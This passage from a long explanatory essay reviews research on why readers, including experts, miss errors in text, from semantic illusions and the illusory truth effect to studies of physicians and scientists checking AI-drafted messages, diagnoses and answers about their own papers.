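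In Beucler and colleagues' first experiment, 100 Americans correctly rejected 20.4% of the distorted questions in their first answer and 35.9% in their final one. On average, 46.1% of the correct final answers had been correct from the start. The second experiment had a shorter deadline of four seconds and a harder grid. First answers were correct for 13.3% of the distorted questions and final answers for 34.4%, and the share of correct final answers that had been correct from the start fell to 28.1%.

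These shares concern only the successes. In both experiments, people answered more than 60% of the distorted questions wrongly both times, although the researchers had chosen questions whose facts most people know. Ordinary readers clearly can detect distortions quickly, but they don't do so very often. The lower figure under tighter limits might also mean that some first answers in the first experiment involved a little deliberation. Beucler and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out all deliberation in either experiment.

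Their revised model replaces a single wrong impulse, which careful thought may or may not correct, with two impulses that arise together. The Ark and the animals prompt the answer "two", while some activation of Noah prompts a sense that the question is faulty. The stronger impulse determines the first answer, and the closer the two are in strength, the more doubt the person feels. Average confidence was about 72% for a wrong first answer to a distorted question and 90% for a correct first answer to a sound question. Participants were least sure of the first answers that they later changed.

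The model offers a plausible mechanism for the second view. Years of study would strengthen the correct impulse until it overrode the incorrect one, or at least left readers with enough doubt to act on. But the experiments did not measure expertise, so this remains a prediction. The evidence that the two impulses compete is also mixed. In the first experiment, people were more confident in their wrong answers on the questions where the illusion was strongest, as the model implies, but this pattern was not reliable in the second.

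Beucler and colleagues also note that people who reach the correct answer had it from the start far more often in some classic reasoning puzzles than in semantic illusions, about 88% of the time for one set of logic problems. They suspect this is because practice with a single rule carries over to every puzzle of the same type. No such rule exists for semantic illusions, because each one requires the reader to retrieve a different fact. If so, an expert's knowledge cannot give her a general ability to spot errors. It would protect her from errors about facts that come to mind quickly, but much less from errors about facts she rarely uses, even within her own subject.

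### Older adults, who know more

People accumulate general knowledge for most of their lives, so comparing age groups is another way to study its effect. *Competing Cues* (Brashier, Umanath and colleagues, 2017) compared younger and older adults on the illusory truth effect. Some of the statements contradicted well-known facts, and a final test measured what each participant knew. Repetition made false statements more believable to younger adults even when they knew better, but to older adults only when they lacked the relevant knowledge.

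This nearly matches the second view's prediction that knowledge overrides fluency in the people who know the most. Testing each person's knowledge also partly addresses Shechter and Klauer's doubt about how much participants in the 2015 experiments really knew.

Older adults do not have the same advantage with the Moses illusion. Umanath, Dolan and Marsh (2014) report in the subtitle of *Ageing and the Moses illusion* that older adults "fall for Moses but if asked directly, stick with Noah". They knew the correct name and could give it when asked, but they did not apply that knowledge to a question that assumed the false one.

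The difference probably comes from what each task requires people to think about. Someone judging whether a statement is true is already thinking about its truth, so she has reason to consult her memory. The name of the person who took the animals on the Ark is only background to someone who has to say how many went. More knowledge seems to help when the task directs people to use it, and to help much less when the error is in a detail they don't need for their answer.

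But age is an imperfect stand-in for expertise. Beucler and colleagues cite studies in which people with greater working-memory capacity, the ability to hold and process several things at once, detected more distortions. That capacity tends to decline with age, which may offset the benefit of older adults' greater knowledge. A 40-year-old specialist has the added knowledge with less of the decline, and might do better on both tasks. Older adults' knowledge is also broad and general, whereas the argument from finer distinctions depends on an expert's deep knowledge of one field.

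### Close substitutes

Much of the best evidence for this view comes from tests that used crude errors. In the spelling task, Richter and colleagues used only falsehoods that nearly everyone had rejected with great certainty. Their check on word association compared the first and last words of each statement. It did not measure how closely the false last word resembled the correct one, and semantic illusions depend on that resemblance. Their paper opens with the example of scientists who review publications in their own field, but a reviewer is unlikely to meet a claim as plainly wrong as "Soft soap is edible" and much more likely to meet one that names a similar enzyme instead of the correct one.

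In their third experiment, Beucler and colleagues measured how much closeness matters by asking 200 people distorted questions that contained either a close substitute, such as Moses for Noah, or a more distant one, such as Goliath. A separate group had rated the questions' similarity to the originals at 39 out of 100 for close substitutes and 23 for distant ones. Each participant answered some questions quickly while remembering a grid, and others at their own pace.

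| Distorted questions correctly rejected | Close substitute | Distant substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Quick answers | 13.5% | 28.9% |
| Unhurried answers | 30.1% | 47.2% |

People who could take their time with a close substitute did about as well as people who had to hurry with a distant one. The benefit of distance does not seem to come from a greater readiness to reject everything, since the two groups did not differ reliably on the sound questions. Even without time pressure, people failed to reject more than half of the questions with distant substitutes. Moses and Goliath were both wrong, and the participants presumably knew as much about Moses as about Goliath, so how well their knowledge protected them depended largely on the error.

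Defenders of deep knowledge can reply that closeness depends on the reader. Moses is a close substitute for Noah only to people who know both mainly as bearded figures from the Old Testament. Training moves the boundary, so that many of the errors a layperson would find plausible become crude ones to a specialist. This is a good reply, and experience does appear to count in practice, since the more experienced radiologists were less often misled by wrong suggestions from software. But moving the boundary does not remove it. A biblical scholar is unlikely to accept Moses on the Ark, yet she might pass over Shem in a sentence about the son whose offence led Noah to curse Canaan. (It was Ham.)

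Writers and editors tend to remove the obvious errors first, so the errors left in a finished draft are more likely to be plausible. An expert who would catch nine out of ten errors picked at random might therefore catch a much smaller share of those in the drafts she reviews.

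## The case that the aim of checking matters more than knowledge

Two haematologists with the same training may read the same letter, and only one may notice that it names the wrong vitamin, because she was looking for mistakes while her colleague was looking for the treatment plan. People who hold the third view think this difference in aim causes most missed errors. They argue that knowledge protects a reader only when she sets out to check the text against it. If she reads to learn, to answer a question or to get a letter signed, she uses little of what she knows, and further study would not help much.

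Defenders of this view can accept many of the results that support the other two. They can say that graduate students missed errors in their own field because they had to answer the questions as well as watch for errors. Wiswede and colleagues found quick checking only in readers whose other tasks had put them in an evaluative frame of mind. Older adults resisted repeated falsehoods when they had to judge truth, but fell for the Moses illusion when they had to answer a question. Readers who aren't trying to check probably behave as Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020) describe. When a claim feels true and no alternative comes easily to mind, they may accept it without the more effortful analysis that would show it to be false.

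If this is right, changing a reader's task should change how many errors she misses, even though her knowledge stays the same. The change should help only with facts she knows.

### Judging truth at first reading

Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh, in *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth* (2020), tested both predictions on the illusory truth effect. Participants first read a list of statements. Half the participants rated how interesting each statement was, and half rated how true it was. Everyone then judged the truth of those statements mixed with new ones. Both groups were warned at the start that some statements were false, so any difference between them had to come from the initial truth rating rather than the warning.

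In the first experiment, with 103 people online, the false statements contradicted fairly well-known facts ("The fastest land animal is the leopard"). People who first rated how interesting the statements were later gave repeated falsehoods an average truth rating of 2.85 on a six-point scale, compared with 2.69 for new ones. People who first rated how true the statements were later gave repeated falsehoods 2.69 and new ones 2.74, which is not a reliable difference. But the second group had spent longer on each statement, 5.6 seconds rather than 4.1, and may have benefited from the extra time or become more sceptical.

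The later experiments dealt with this by adding facts that hardly anyone knows, such as the name of the twenty-first president of the United States. Extra time or general scepticism should help with those facts too. In the third and fourth experiments, with 68 and 89 students, a multiple-choice test at the end established which facts each student knew. The fourth experiment also left two days between the first reading and the final judgment.

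| Average truth rating of false statements (1 to 6) | Rated interest first: new / repeated | Rated truth first: new / repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Student knew the fact, tested the same day | 2.66 / 2.95 | 2.44 / 2.32 |
| Student did not know it, same day | 3.93 / 4.07 | 3.87 / 4.02 |
| Student knew the fact, tested two days later | 2.67 / 2.87 | 2.61 / 2.52 |
| Student did not know it, two days later | 3.96 / 4.10 | 3.91 / 4.08 |

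Judging truth at first reading removed the effect of repetition when students knew the fact and left it intact when they did not. The benefit therefore held only for readers with the relevant knowledge. (The second experiment, which estimated knowledge from published norms instead of testing each student, had a similar pattern, but the difference between known and unknown facts was not statistically reliable.)

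It is unclear whether the students became more sensitive to errors or just readier to call things false, because Brashier and colleagues analysed only the false statements and so did not measure false alarms. There is some indirect evidence of a real gain. In the third experiment, students who had first judged truth rated known falsehoods 2.38 on average, against 2.80 for the other group, but the two groups rated unknown falsehoods almost the same (3.94 and 4.01). A general rise in suspicion would probably have lowered both ratings. But this difference was not reliable in the second or fourth experiment.

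Readers can still miss an error when the effect of repetition is removed. In the second experiment, students who had first judged truth still accepted 43% of the repeated falsehoods about well-known facts, and 46% of the new ones. Some of those students didn't know the facts, since only 58% of the people in the norming sample had recalled them. Even so, the early judgment only lowered acceptance of repeated falsehoods to about the level of new ones. A reviewer who reads for truth may be less likely to believe a false claim because it reappears in the next draft, but she could still have accepted it in the first.

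The result extends beyond trivia to news headlines. In two experiments with 575 people in total, Calvillo and Smelter (2020), in *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, found that focusing on accuracy at first reading made people less inclined to believe headlines just because they had seen them before.

Correcting a text demands more of a reader than rating it. Brashier and colleagues describe a study, *Reducing reliance on inaccurate information* (Rapp, Hinze and colleagues, 2014), in which readers struck out errors and wrote in corrections as they read. One error was the claim that wearing a seat belt makes a person less likely to survive a car accident. The readers later judged such claims to be less true. *The Potential Benefits of Truth Checking as a Learning Activity* (Arcos, Hausman and Storm, 2023) cites this work among several studies in which checking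 for truth kept people from picking up misinformation. A reader who corrects an error has to retrieve the right fact, and Richter and colleagues had already argued that having a replacement makes a falsehood easier to reject. But later belief measures checking only indirectly, since it depends on how well people remember their corrections, and it doesn't show how many correct sentences they struck out by mistake.

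One earlier result is a problem for this view. The story readers who judged each sentence for errors were reading to check, yet they missed more than half of the errors they knew enough to catch. A defender could reply that they drifted back into following the plot, but if so, an instruction to check does not guarantee that readers keep checking.

### When errors are common

Readers who rarely find errors may stop looking for them. Bottoms and colleagues found that people were better at detecting distorted questions when distortions were more common, although they still missed many. The higher prevalence can't have taught them more about the facts in the questions, so it must have changed how they read the questions or how they decided whether one was distorted.

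Both are possible. People might compare the text with their memory more carefully when they expect errors. Or they might make the same comparison as before and need less evidence to object, since an odd feeling about a sentence is more likely to mean something when half the sentences are wrong. Signal detection theory can show how far that second change could go on its own. A reader who wants to keep the total cost of her mistakes low should flag a statement when its impression of wrongness exceeds

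t = d'/2 + ln(β)/d'

where β = [(1 − p)/p] × (cost of a false alarm/cost of a miss).

Here p is the share of statements that are false, d' is the reader's sensitivity, and t is measured from the average impression that true statements make. As errors become rarer, β grows and the threshold rises. The figures below are for a hypothetical reader whose sensitivity stays at 1.5.

| Share of statements that are false | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
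|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Equal | 77% | 23% |
| 5% | Equal | 11% | 0.3% |
| 5% | Ten times as high | 63% | 12% |

Her detection rate falls from 77% to 11%, although she can tell true from false just as well as before. No one calculates a threshold like this while reading, and a real reader has to guess how common errors are. But experimenters often distort half of their questions, while errors in professional documents are usually much rarer, so detection rates may be far lower at work than in the laboratory, even with the same reader and type of error.

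Treating a miss as ten times worse than a false alarm restores most of the loss but produces more false alarms. In a document of 100 statements with five errors, the reader in the last row would find about three of the errors and wrongly flag about eleven correct statements. Looking up all fourteen or so is worthwhile for a drug protocol, but perhaps not for a newsletter.

The experiments that counted false alarms mostly found a change in readers' threshold for reporting an error. Kamas and colleagues asked some students only to look for distorted questions, and others to answer the questions as well. The first group found more distortions but was not reliably better at telling distorted questions from undistorted ones. This is evidence against the third view, because the two groups differed in almost nothing except their aim.

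In another of their experiments, 27 students studied the true facts before the test. Some study sentences had the critical term in capitals ("NOAH took two animals of each kind"), some had the answer in capitals ("TWO"), and some had no capitals. Students later detected 75% of the distortions when the critical term had been in capitals, 63% when the answer had been in capitals, and 70% when there had been no capitals. The order was reversed for sound questions, which they answered correctly 90%, 94% and 93% of the time, respectively. Sensitivity again did not differ reliably.

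Defenders can fairly answer that a lower threshold for flagging sentences is still useful. A professional usually looks up a sentence she has flagged before deleting it, so a false alarm takes a few minutes to resolve. In a laboratory test without reference books, the same false alarm counts as a mistake. A reader who can check what she flags will remove more errors from the document, even if the aim of checking only makes her more willing to object.

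### Paying readers to be right

People might look harder for an error if missing it would lose them money. Speckmann and Unkelbach tested this in two experiments with 613 students in total. One group received a flat payment. A second group also gained 15 cents for each correct answer and lost 15 cents for each wrong one. For a third group, the amount was 30 cents, and those students could earn up to €12 on top of their €4 flat payment. Students lost nothing by answering "don't know."

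| Average number of responses per student | No incentive | 15 cents | 30 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted questions (20): gave the illusory answer | 8.92 | 8.24 | 7.78 |
| Distorted questions: said it can't be answered | 8.75 | 8.96 | 9.13 |
| Distorted questions: said "don't know" | 1.75 | 2.28 | 2.37 |
| Sound questions (20): said it can't be answered | 2.22 | 2.20 | 2.20 |

The students with the most at stake gave about one fewer illusory answer in twenty. The trend was reliable in the first experiment and in the two combined, but not in the second alone. Incentives did not reliably increase the number of correct answers, but they did increase "don't know" answers, for sound questions as well as distorted ones. If "can't be answered" counts as flagging an error, the pooled averages give a d' of about 1.06 without incentives and 1.12 with the highest ones, which is practically no change.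 The students seem to have become more cautious about answering without getting better at finding errors.

Nieman Lab's *Paying people to be more mindful of the truth* (2021) describes a similar failure in Brashier's later work on illusory truth, which offered people a $1 bonus for accuracy. A single reminder had no effect, and neither did repeated reminders in a second experiment. People who tended to think analytically did not respond to the money any better than others.

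These results rule out a simple version of the third view, on which readers miss errors because they don't care enough. Its defenders need to define an aim as what a reader does with each sentence, not how much she wants to be right. Students who could win €12 still read each question in order to answer it. Rating the truth of each statement made students consider whether it was true, and that changed the result without any payment. The distinction is reasonable, but it narrows the claim considerably. Telling reviewers that accuracy matters, or that they will be held responsible for mistakes, would then resemble the payment more than the rating task.

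### Scientists checking AI answers about their own papers

The experiments described so far tested mostly students, on trivia and headlines. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) came much closer to professional review of AI text. It studied ten scientists and engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center with 10 to 45 years of research experience. Each chose three papers they had written, which few readers could know better, and composed twelve questions about them. An AI system then searched the papers for relevant sentences and wrote the answers.

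To find out what could go wrong in such answers, the researchers had first worked with three other experienced scientists. Two of those scientists asked 68 questions about their own papers and commented on what the system produced. From their comments, the team drew up 20 error patterns in seven categories. They then turned the patterns into a list of questions that a reader could ask of any answer. One was whether all the information in a citation is correct, including the authors, year, title, journal and digital identifier. (The list left out three patterns that concern failures of the system itself, because recognising those requires technical knowledge of AI.)

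Each of the ten scientists had a two-hour session. In the first part, they read the answers for the first time and said aloud whatever they found wrong. In the second part, they went through the answers with the list. The table gives the number of scientists who reported some of the errors in each part.

| Kind of error | Unaided | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterprets the paper | 10 | 0 |
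| Right in outline but wrong in details | 8 | 2 |
| Misses the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Misunderstands the question | 8 | 1 |
| Invents or wrongly defines terms | 1 | 0 |
| Invents numbers | 1 | 0 |
| Invents pages, sections, tables or figures | 1 | 2 |
| Invents all or part of a citation | 1 | 8 |
| Invents equations | 2 | Not on the list |
| Invents technical content | 3 | Not on the list |
| Invents facts from outside the paper | 3 | Not on the list |

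(The low figures in the last column suggest that it mostly counts errors a scientist had not already reported, since nobody can have forgotten how to recognise a misinterpretation.)

Without the list, the scientists were very good at noticing when an answer got their work wrong. One objected at once to an answer from the system that said a diffractive optic works by "reflection, refraction, absorption, and diffusion", because it works by diffraction, as the name implies. A layperson would find the error plausible and accept it, since the sentence was fluent and its terms all belonged to optics. This is some of the best support in the study for the view that deep knowledge protects readers from such errors.

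Yet no specific type of invention drew comments from more than three scientists, and only one reported an invented citation. One noticed a faulty reference because the system had got that scientist's own name wrong. When they had the list, eight reported invented citations. That figure is uncertain because the paper's text names only five people who found them in the second part, but either number would be a large increase.

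The increase is striking because the researchers had already asked the scientists to look for shortcomings, and all ten compared the answers with their papers as they went. They examined numbers, tables and equations closely, but did not check references with the same care. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suspect that the scientists did not know that AI systems commonly invent citations, and that checking bibliographic details was too much work in a limited session. So a general aim of finding errors was not enough, and it seems to matter exactly what the reader sets out to compare.

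However, most of the missed citation errors were probably not semantic illusions. A scientist is unlikely to know a paper's digital identifier or first page number by heart, even if she cites the paper often. Like the wrong dose in the hospital letter, an invented identifier contradicts nothing in the reader's memory, and she can find it only by looking at the record. The list helped by sending her to the record. From it she also learned that AI systems make up references, which decades of aeroacoustics had not taught her. The result therefore supports using a specific checklist more clearly than it supports the claim that the aim matters and knowledge doesn't.

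The design also leaves other explanations open. Only ten scientists took part, there was no control group, and everyone had already read and commented on the answers before seeing the list. A second reading without the list might have produced part of the gain, since people reading an answer for the first time are busy working out what it means and have less attention for its references. If rereading explained the whole gain, though, one might expect people to report more of every kind of error they had mostly missed, and reports of invented terms and numbers did not rise at all. But that comparison is weak because the system may have made up citations far more often than numbers, which would have left more invented citations to find.

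The counts also cannot separate the scientists' ability to detect errors from their readiness to object. They record how many scientists reported each type of error, but not what share of the errors present they found or how many correct statements they wrongly criticised. Asking whether every detail of a citation is right could plausibly make people doubt good references as well as bad ones. This may matter less for citations, because a reader can settle the doubt by comparing the reference with the original. Judgments such as whether an answer flows logically cannot be checked against a record, so a leading question could easily produce complaints.

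The system used Mixtral-8x7B, an open model small enough to run on local machines and much weaker than the leading models of 2026. Stronger systems may well invent fewer citations, but if the effect of prevalence carries over, readers would also become less likely to notice the invented ones that remain. The scientists also found the list of questions tiring. It has 34 questions according to the paper (the printed version has 31), and a reviewer who had to ask them all of every answer would probably begin to skip some.

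### Aim and knowledge together

The three views are easier to reconcile than their supporters' disagreements suggest. Suppose that K is the chance that a reader knows the fact an error contradicts. If she knows it, let q be the chance that the false term looks wrong to her on a quick reading, and A the chance that she makes a deliberate comparison when it doesn't. If a deliberate comparison always succeeds, her chance of catching the error is

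K × [q + (1 − q) × A]

People who think experts stay susceptible claim that q is well below 1 even for experts. The case for deep knowledge is that training raises q as well as K. On the third view, differences in A explain most of the difference between readers who catch errors and readers who don't.

Whether aim or knowledge matters more depends on the error, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the specialist knows the relevant fact 90% of the time and the general reader knows it 30% of the time. Suppose also that A is 0.1 for someone reading for another purpose and 0.8 for someone checking. Finally, suppose an obvious error looks wrong to the specialist 40% of the time and a subtle one only 5% of the time, while either kind looks wrong to the general reader 5% of the time.

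| Chance of catching the error | Reading for another purpose | Checking |
|---|---|---|
| General reader, either error | 4% | 24% |
| Specialist, obvious error | 41% | 79% |
| Specialist, subtle error | 13% | 73% |

For the obvious error, the specialist does better without checking than the general reader does with it, so knowledge matters more. For the subtle error, the order reverses, and a general reader who checks will beat a specialist who doesn't. Since the errors left in a finished draft tend to be subtle, the third view is probably most nearly right about the errors that reviewers actually face. (The assumption that a deliberate comparison always succeeds is generous. The story readers' misses suggest that people can look straight at a false statement, with the intention of judging it, and still not retrieve the fact that refutes it.)

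The formula also limits what an aim can achieve, because even a reader who compares every statement with her memory cannot raise her chance of catching an error above K. Students gained no protection from judging the truth of facts they didn't know. Brashier and colleagues observe that a person without background knowledge has to consult outside sources, which takes longer than searching memory. The same applies to experts when a statement concerns a particular patient, case or publication rather than the general facts of their field. The NASA scientists knew their own papers well, but they still needed to open the references to find out which were real.

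## Whether the laboratory finding holds when clinicians check AI output

A physician reading an AI draft about her own patient differs from a student answering trivia questions. She has years of practice, a professional duty to get the message right and, usually, easy access to the patient's record. She is also busy, and nobody has warned her that some of the sentences are wrong. Those who think experts stay susceptible expect the laboratory result to hold for her, because familiar clinical phrases should feel right to her much as Moses feels right on the Ark. Those who credit deep knowledge expect her to miss only subtle errors. Those who stress the reader's aim expect the outcome to depend on whether she reads the draft to check it or to get it sent.

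Most experiments on clinicians and AI concern automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output in place of one's own checking or judgment. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research. The term covers two easily confused mistakes, overlooking an error and knowingly deferring to the machine. A haematologist who lets "vitamin D" stand in a letter about warfarin has overlooked an error. An example of deferring is a radiologist who is leaning towards a biopsy but isn't sure. She sees that the software rates the shadow on the mammogram as probably harmless, and she accepts its rating over her own view.

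Only overlooking an error resembles the Moses illusion. To distinguish it from deferring to the AI, researchers need to know what the clinician would have concluded without the AI's answer, and many experiments do not establish that.

### Approving drafted messages

Biro and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing everyday use of AI drafts, in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. According to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore-Washington area each worked through 18 messages like those patients send through a hospital's website. Every message came with an AI-drafted reply, which the physician could edit before "sending" it.

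Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors found in four of the 18 drafts. One had a typo in a medication's name. Another gave out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

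For each of the four errors, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to make an adequate correction, and only one physician corrected all four. On average, they let through about two thirds of the faulty drafts. The exact rates are uncertain with so few physicians, since 13 misses out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 41% to 85%. Even 41% would be a serious problem for a clinic that relies on the physician's review.

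A physician needs to do something different to catch each of these errors. The typo is the nearest thing to a semantic illusion, because a slightly wrong name still makes the reader think of the right drug, leaving little reason to check the spelling. Some physicians who missed the error in the vaccination advice may not have known that the guidance had changed. The other two drafts may not have contained any false sentences, since what they say about stomach viruses may be true. To see that the reply is dangerous, the physician has to work out from the patient's message what could be wrong with the patient and compare that conclusion with the draft.

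The ketoacidosis result is hard to reconcile with the view that deep knowledge protects readers. Primary care physicians learn the signs of ketoacidosis early in their training and know that missing it can kill a child, yet Medical Economics reports that only five of the 20 flagged the omission in the draft. A defender of that view can answer that knowledge helps only if something brings it to mind, and that a reply about a stomach bug brings stomach bugs to mind. That is probably right, but a defender who says so accepts most of the first view.

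Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft without changing anything. Since 65% to 75% missed each error, between 20% and 40% must have edited the draft and still left the error in. Those physicians were clearly reading at least part of the text critically. The ones who changed nothing may have read it carefully and agreed with it, or may hardly have read it.

Biro and colleagues suspect that the sound drafts led the physicians to pay less attention. This agrees with the laboratory finding that people detect fewer distortions when distortions are rare. Four of the 18 drafts (22%) were faulty, and if serious errors are rarer in a working clinic, physicians there may catch an even smaller share. But nobody's health depended on the simulated replies, and a physician who knows the child and is responsible for the outcome might read more closely. However, when Speckmann and Unkelbach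 offered their students money, detection barely improved.

AI wrote all 18 drafts, so the study cannot show whether physicians would have done better with drafts from a nurse, or whether they would have recognised the ketoacidosis if they had answered the message without a draft. Its main measure was whether the reply the physician sent still contained the error. This gives a detection rate but no false-alarm rate, so it does not measure how well physicians could tell wrong drafts from correct ones.

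In a survey afterwards, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% said they trusted them, and 75% thought them safe to use. The physicians had just missed the errors in most of the planned test cases, so their impression of safety can't have come from successful checking. It may have come from the 14 drafts that were fine.

### Flawed advice on a diagnosis

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a trial with physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 and have since published it in *NEJM AI*. They report in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* that all 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on what large language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

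The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult their usual reference sources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians scored each answer, without knowing which group it came from, on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

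| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The averages understate the effect of a planted error, because the second group also saw three sound recommendations. If both groups did equally well on the sound cases, the raw gap of 11.6 points in the reasoning score means a gap of about 23 points on the flawed ones. The averages also understate the effect because only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Even so, if the groups did equally well on the sound cases and the flawed cases were no harder than the others, the second group ranked the correct diagnosis first in about 62% of the flawed cases.

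No group in the trial worked without AI, so it compares flawed recommendations with error-free ones and cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice. If physicians would have scored 80% on their own, error-free advice added about 5 points, and the mixture of flawed and sound advice took away about 7. If they would have scored 74%, the mixture did almost no harm, and nearly the whole gap between the groups came from the help that error-free advice provided.

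Two other studies make it more likely that incorrect AI output reduces clinicians' accuracy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals that did have a baseline. Correct AI advice raised the chance of an accurate decision tenfold (presumably the odds, since a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold), while incorrect advice pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline. Sánchez also describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Among cancers the AI had missed, the median share they found fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

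The breast-screening result is especially relevant to text review because it involves omissions. The readers seem to have overlooked cancers that they were able to see. They could find most of those cancers unaided, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain the misses. The software had not marked the cancers, so the readers weren't deferring to a wrong statement about them. A physician who reads a calm reply about a stomach bug may similarly overlook a child's ketoacidosis. But the experiment was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

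Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu wrote in reply to the trial by Qazi and colleagues that wrong information from colleagues has the same effect as wrong information from AI. An experiment by Gaube and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, supports this. Physicians received the same incorrect advice labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and it reduced their diagnostic accuracy to a similar extent. Physicians may therefore be no more likely to accept wrong advice from AI than from each other.

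The reply is a fair defence of AI, but it does not make the physician a better safeguard. If she follows wrong advice whatever its source, the quality of the final decision depends heavily on how often the source is wrong. The reply also suggests that "automation bias" is a slightly misleading name for what the trial measured, which looks more like ordinary trust in a second opinion. The 20-hour course cannot have removed that trust, though Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained physicians, so it cannot show whether the course reduced it.

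### Whether experience helps

If clinicians follow wrong advice because they are unsure of their own judgment, experience should protect them. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), before AI-written text was common in clinics. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and graded each on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. They believed a new AI system was suggesting the grades, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

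Two later experiments varied experience in similar ways. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI, which sometimes marked a harmless structure as an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel). In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists 15 invented breast cases as text rather than images. Each case included an estimate of cancer risk, which was badly wrong in about half of the readings. Ten trainees were in their first three years, and the other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a breast imaging rotation.

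| Task and readers | Comparison condition | With wrong AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms graded correctly: inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Harmless scans rated unremarkable: inexperienced | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| Written breast cases managed correctly: early trainees | 77.3% | 45.3% |
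| Advanced trainees | 90.7% | 89.3% |

(The comparison condition is correct AI advice for the mammograms and the written cases, and no AI for the brain scans.)

Experience helped in all three experiments, but it is unclear how much it protects readers. Very experienced radiologists still got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Very experienced readers of brain scans did not change at all, though that result comes from only 30 readings. Perhaps the strangest result is that fourth- and fifth-year trainees barely changed, while the very experienced radiologists were easily misled.

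The errors in the written cases were probably much easier to reject. The wrong estimates differed from the correct ones by 33 to 80 percentage points, with a median of 41, so a case that read like cancer might come with a low risk estimate. Wrong estimates were also common, and no run of correct ones had built up trust. On a five-point scale, the advanced trainees' median confidence in the AI was 5 when its estimate was right and 1 when it was wrong, so they clearly noticed a problem. The early trainees' confidence fell only from 4 to 3.

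The simulation included only ten trainees in each group and no specialists, so it provides little evidence about how practising radiologists would perform. Because the patients were invented and had no biopsy results, two radiologists decided by consensus which answers were correct. The early trainees also struggled partly because they lacked knowledge. Even with correct AI estimates, they put only 44% of the cancers in the right category, so they could hardly be expected to overrule incorrect estimates.

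The mammogram experiment raises a different difficulty, which is that deferring can be sensible. Suppose that a case has two possible answers. The radiologist is right on her own with probability a, the software is right with probability b, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, one of them must be right, and the chance that it is the software is

b(1 − a) / [b(1 − a) + a(1 − b)]

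This is more than half whenever b is greater than a. In the experiment, the radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a probability from a run of successes, puts the reliability of software with that record at 11/12, or about 92%. A radiologist who is right 80% of the time should then side with the software, which would be right in 73% of their disagreements. In the next 40 cases, however, the suggestions were right only 70% of the time. At that rate, the software would be right in just 37% of disagreements, and she should keep her own answer. (The real scale has more than two grades, so the numbers are only illustrative.)

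On this reasoning, an experienced radiologist defers less to the software because her own judgment is more accurate and she knows it. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* reports that the inexperienced radiologists had less confidence in their own grades. Deferring less is a real benefit, but it does not show that an expert is better at noticing a false term in a sentence. A reader who misses a wrong drug name has not weighed her opinion against the software's, so more confidence in her opinion would not have helped, and it might even lead her to check less. Confidence may therefore protect experts from wrong advice on hard cases but not from missing errors in routine letters.

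Physicians who resist advice also lose the benefit of correct suggestions. According to *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions significantly improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. The specialists may have had little room to improve, or they may have paid little attention to the suggestions. A physician who ignores every suggestion can't be misled, but ignoring them doesn't show an ability to tell good suggestions from bad. The very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment do seem to have been somewhat better at this than their juniors, since they did as well when the suggestion was right and much better when it was wrong.

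Rates from experiments like these probably exaggerate how often clinicians follow wrong advice at work, since the researchers chose hard cases and planted many errors. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on AI in infectious disease consultation, cites a study of an older technology, automated readings of heart tracings. Clinicians usually rejected incorrect diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, but they accepted them in about a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs to control the heart rhythm or prevent clots. Many statements in an AI-written letter are harder to verify than a heart tracing, which a clinician can inspect in seconds.

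### Showing physicians where to doubt

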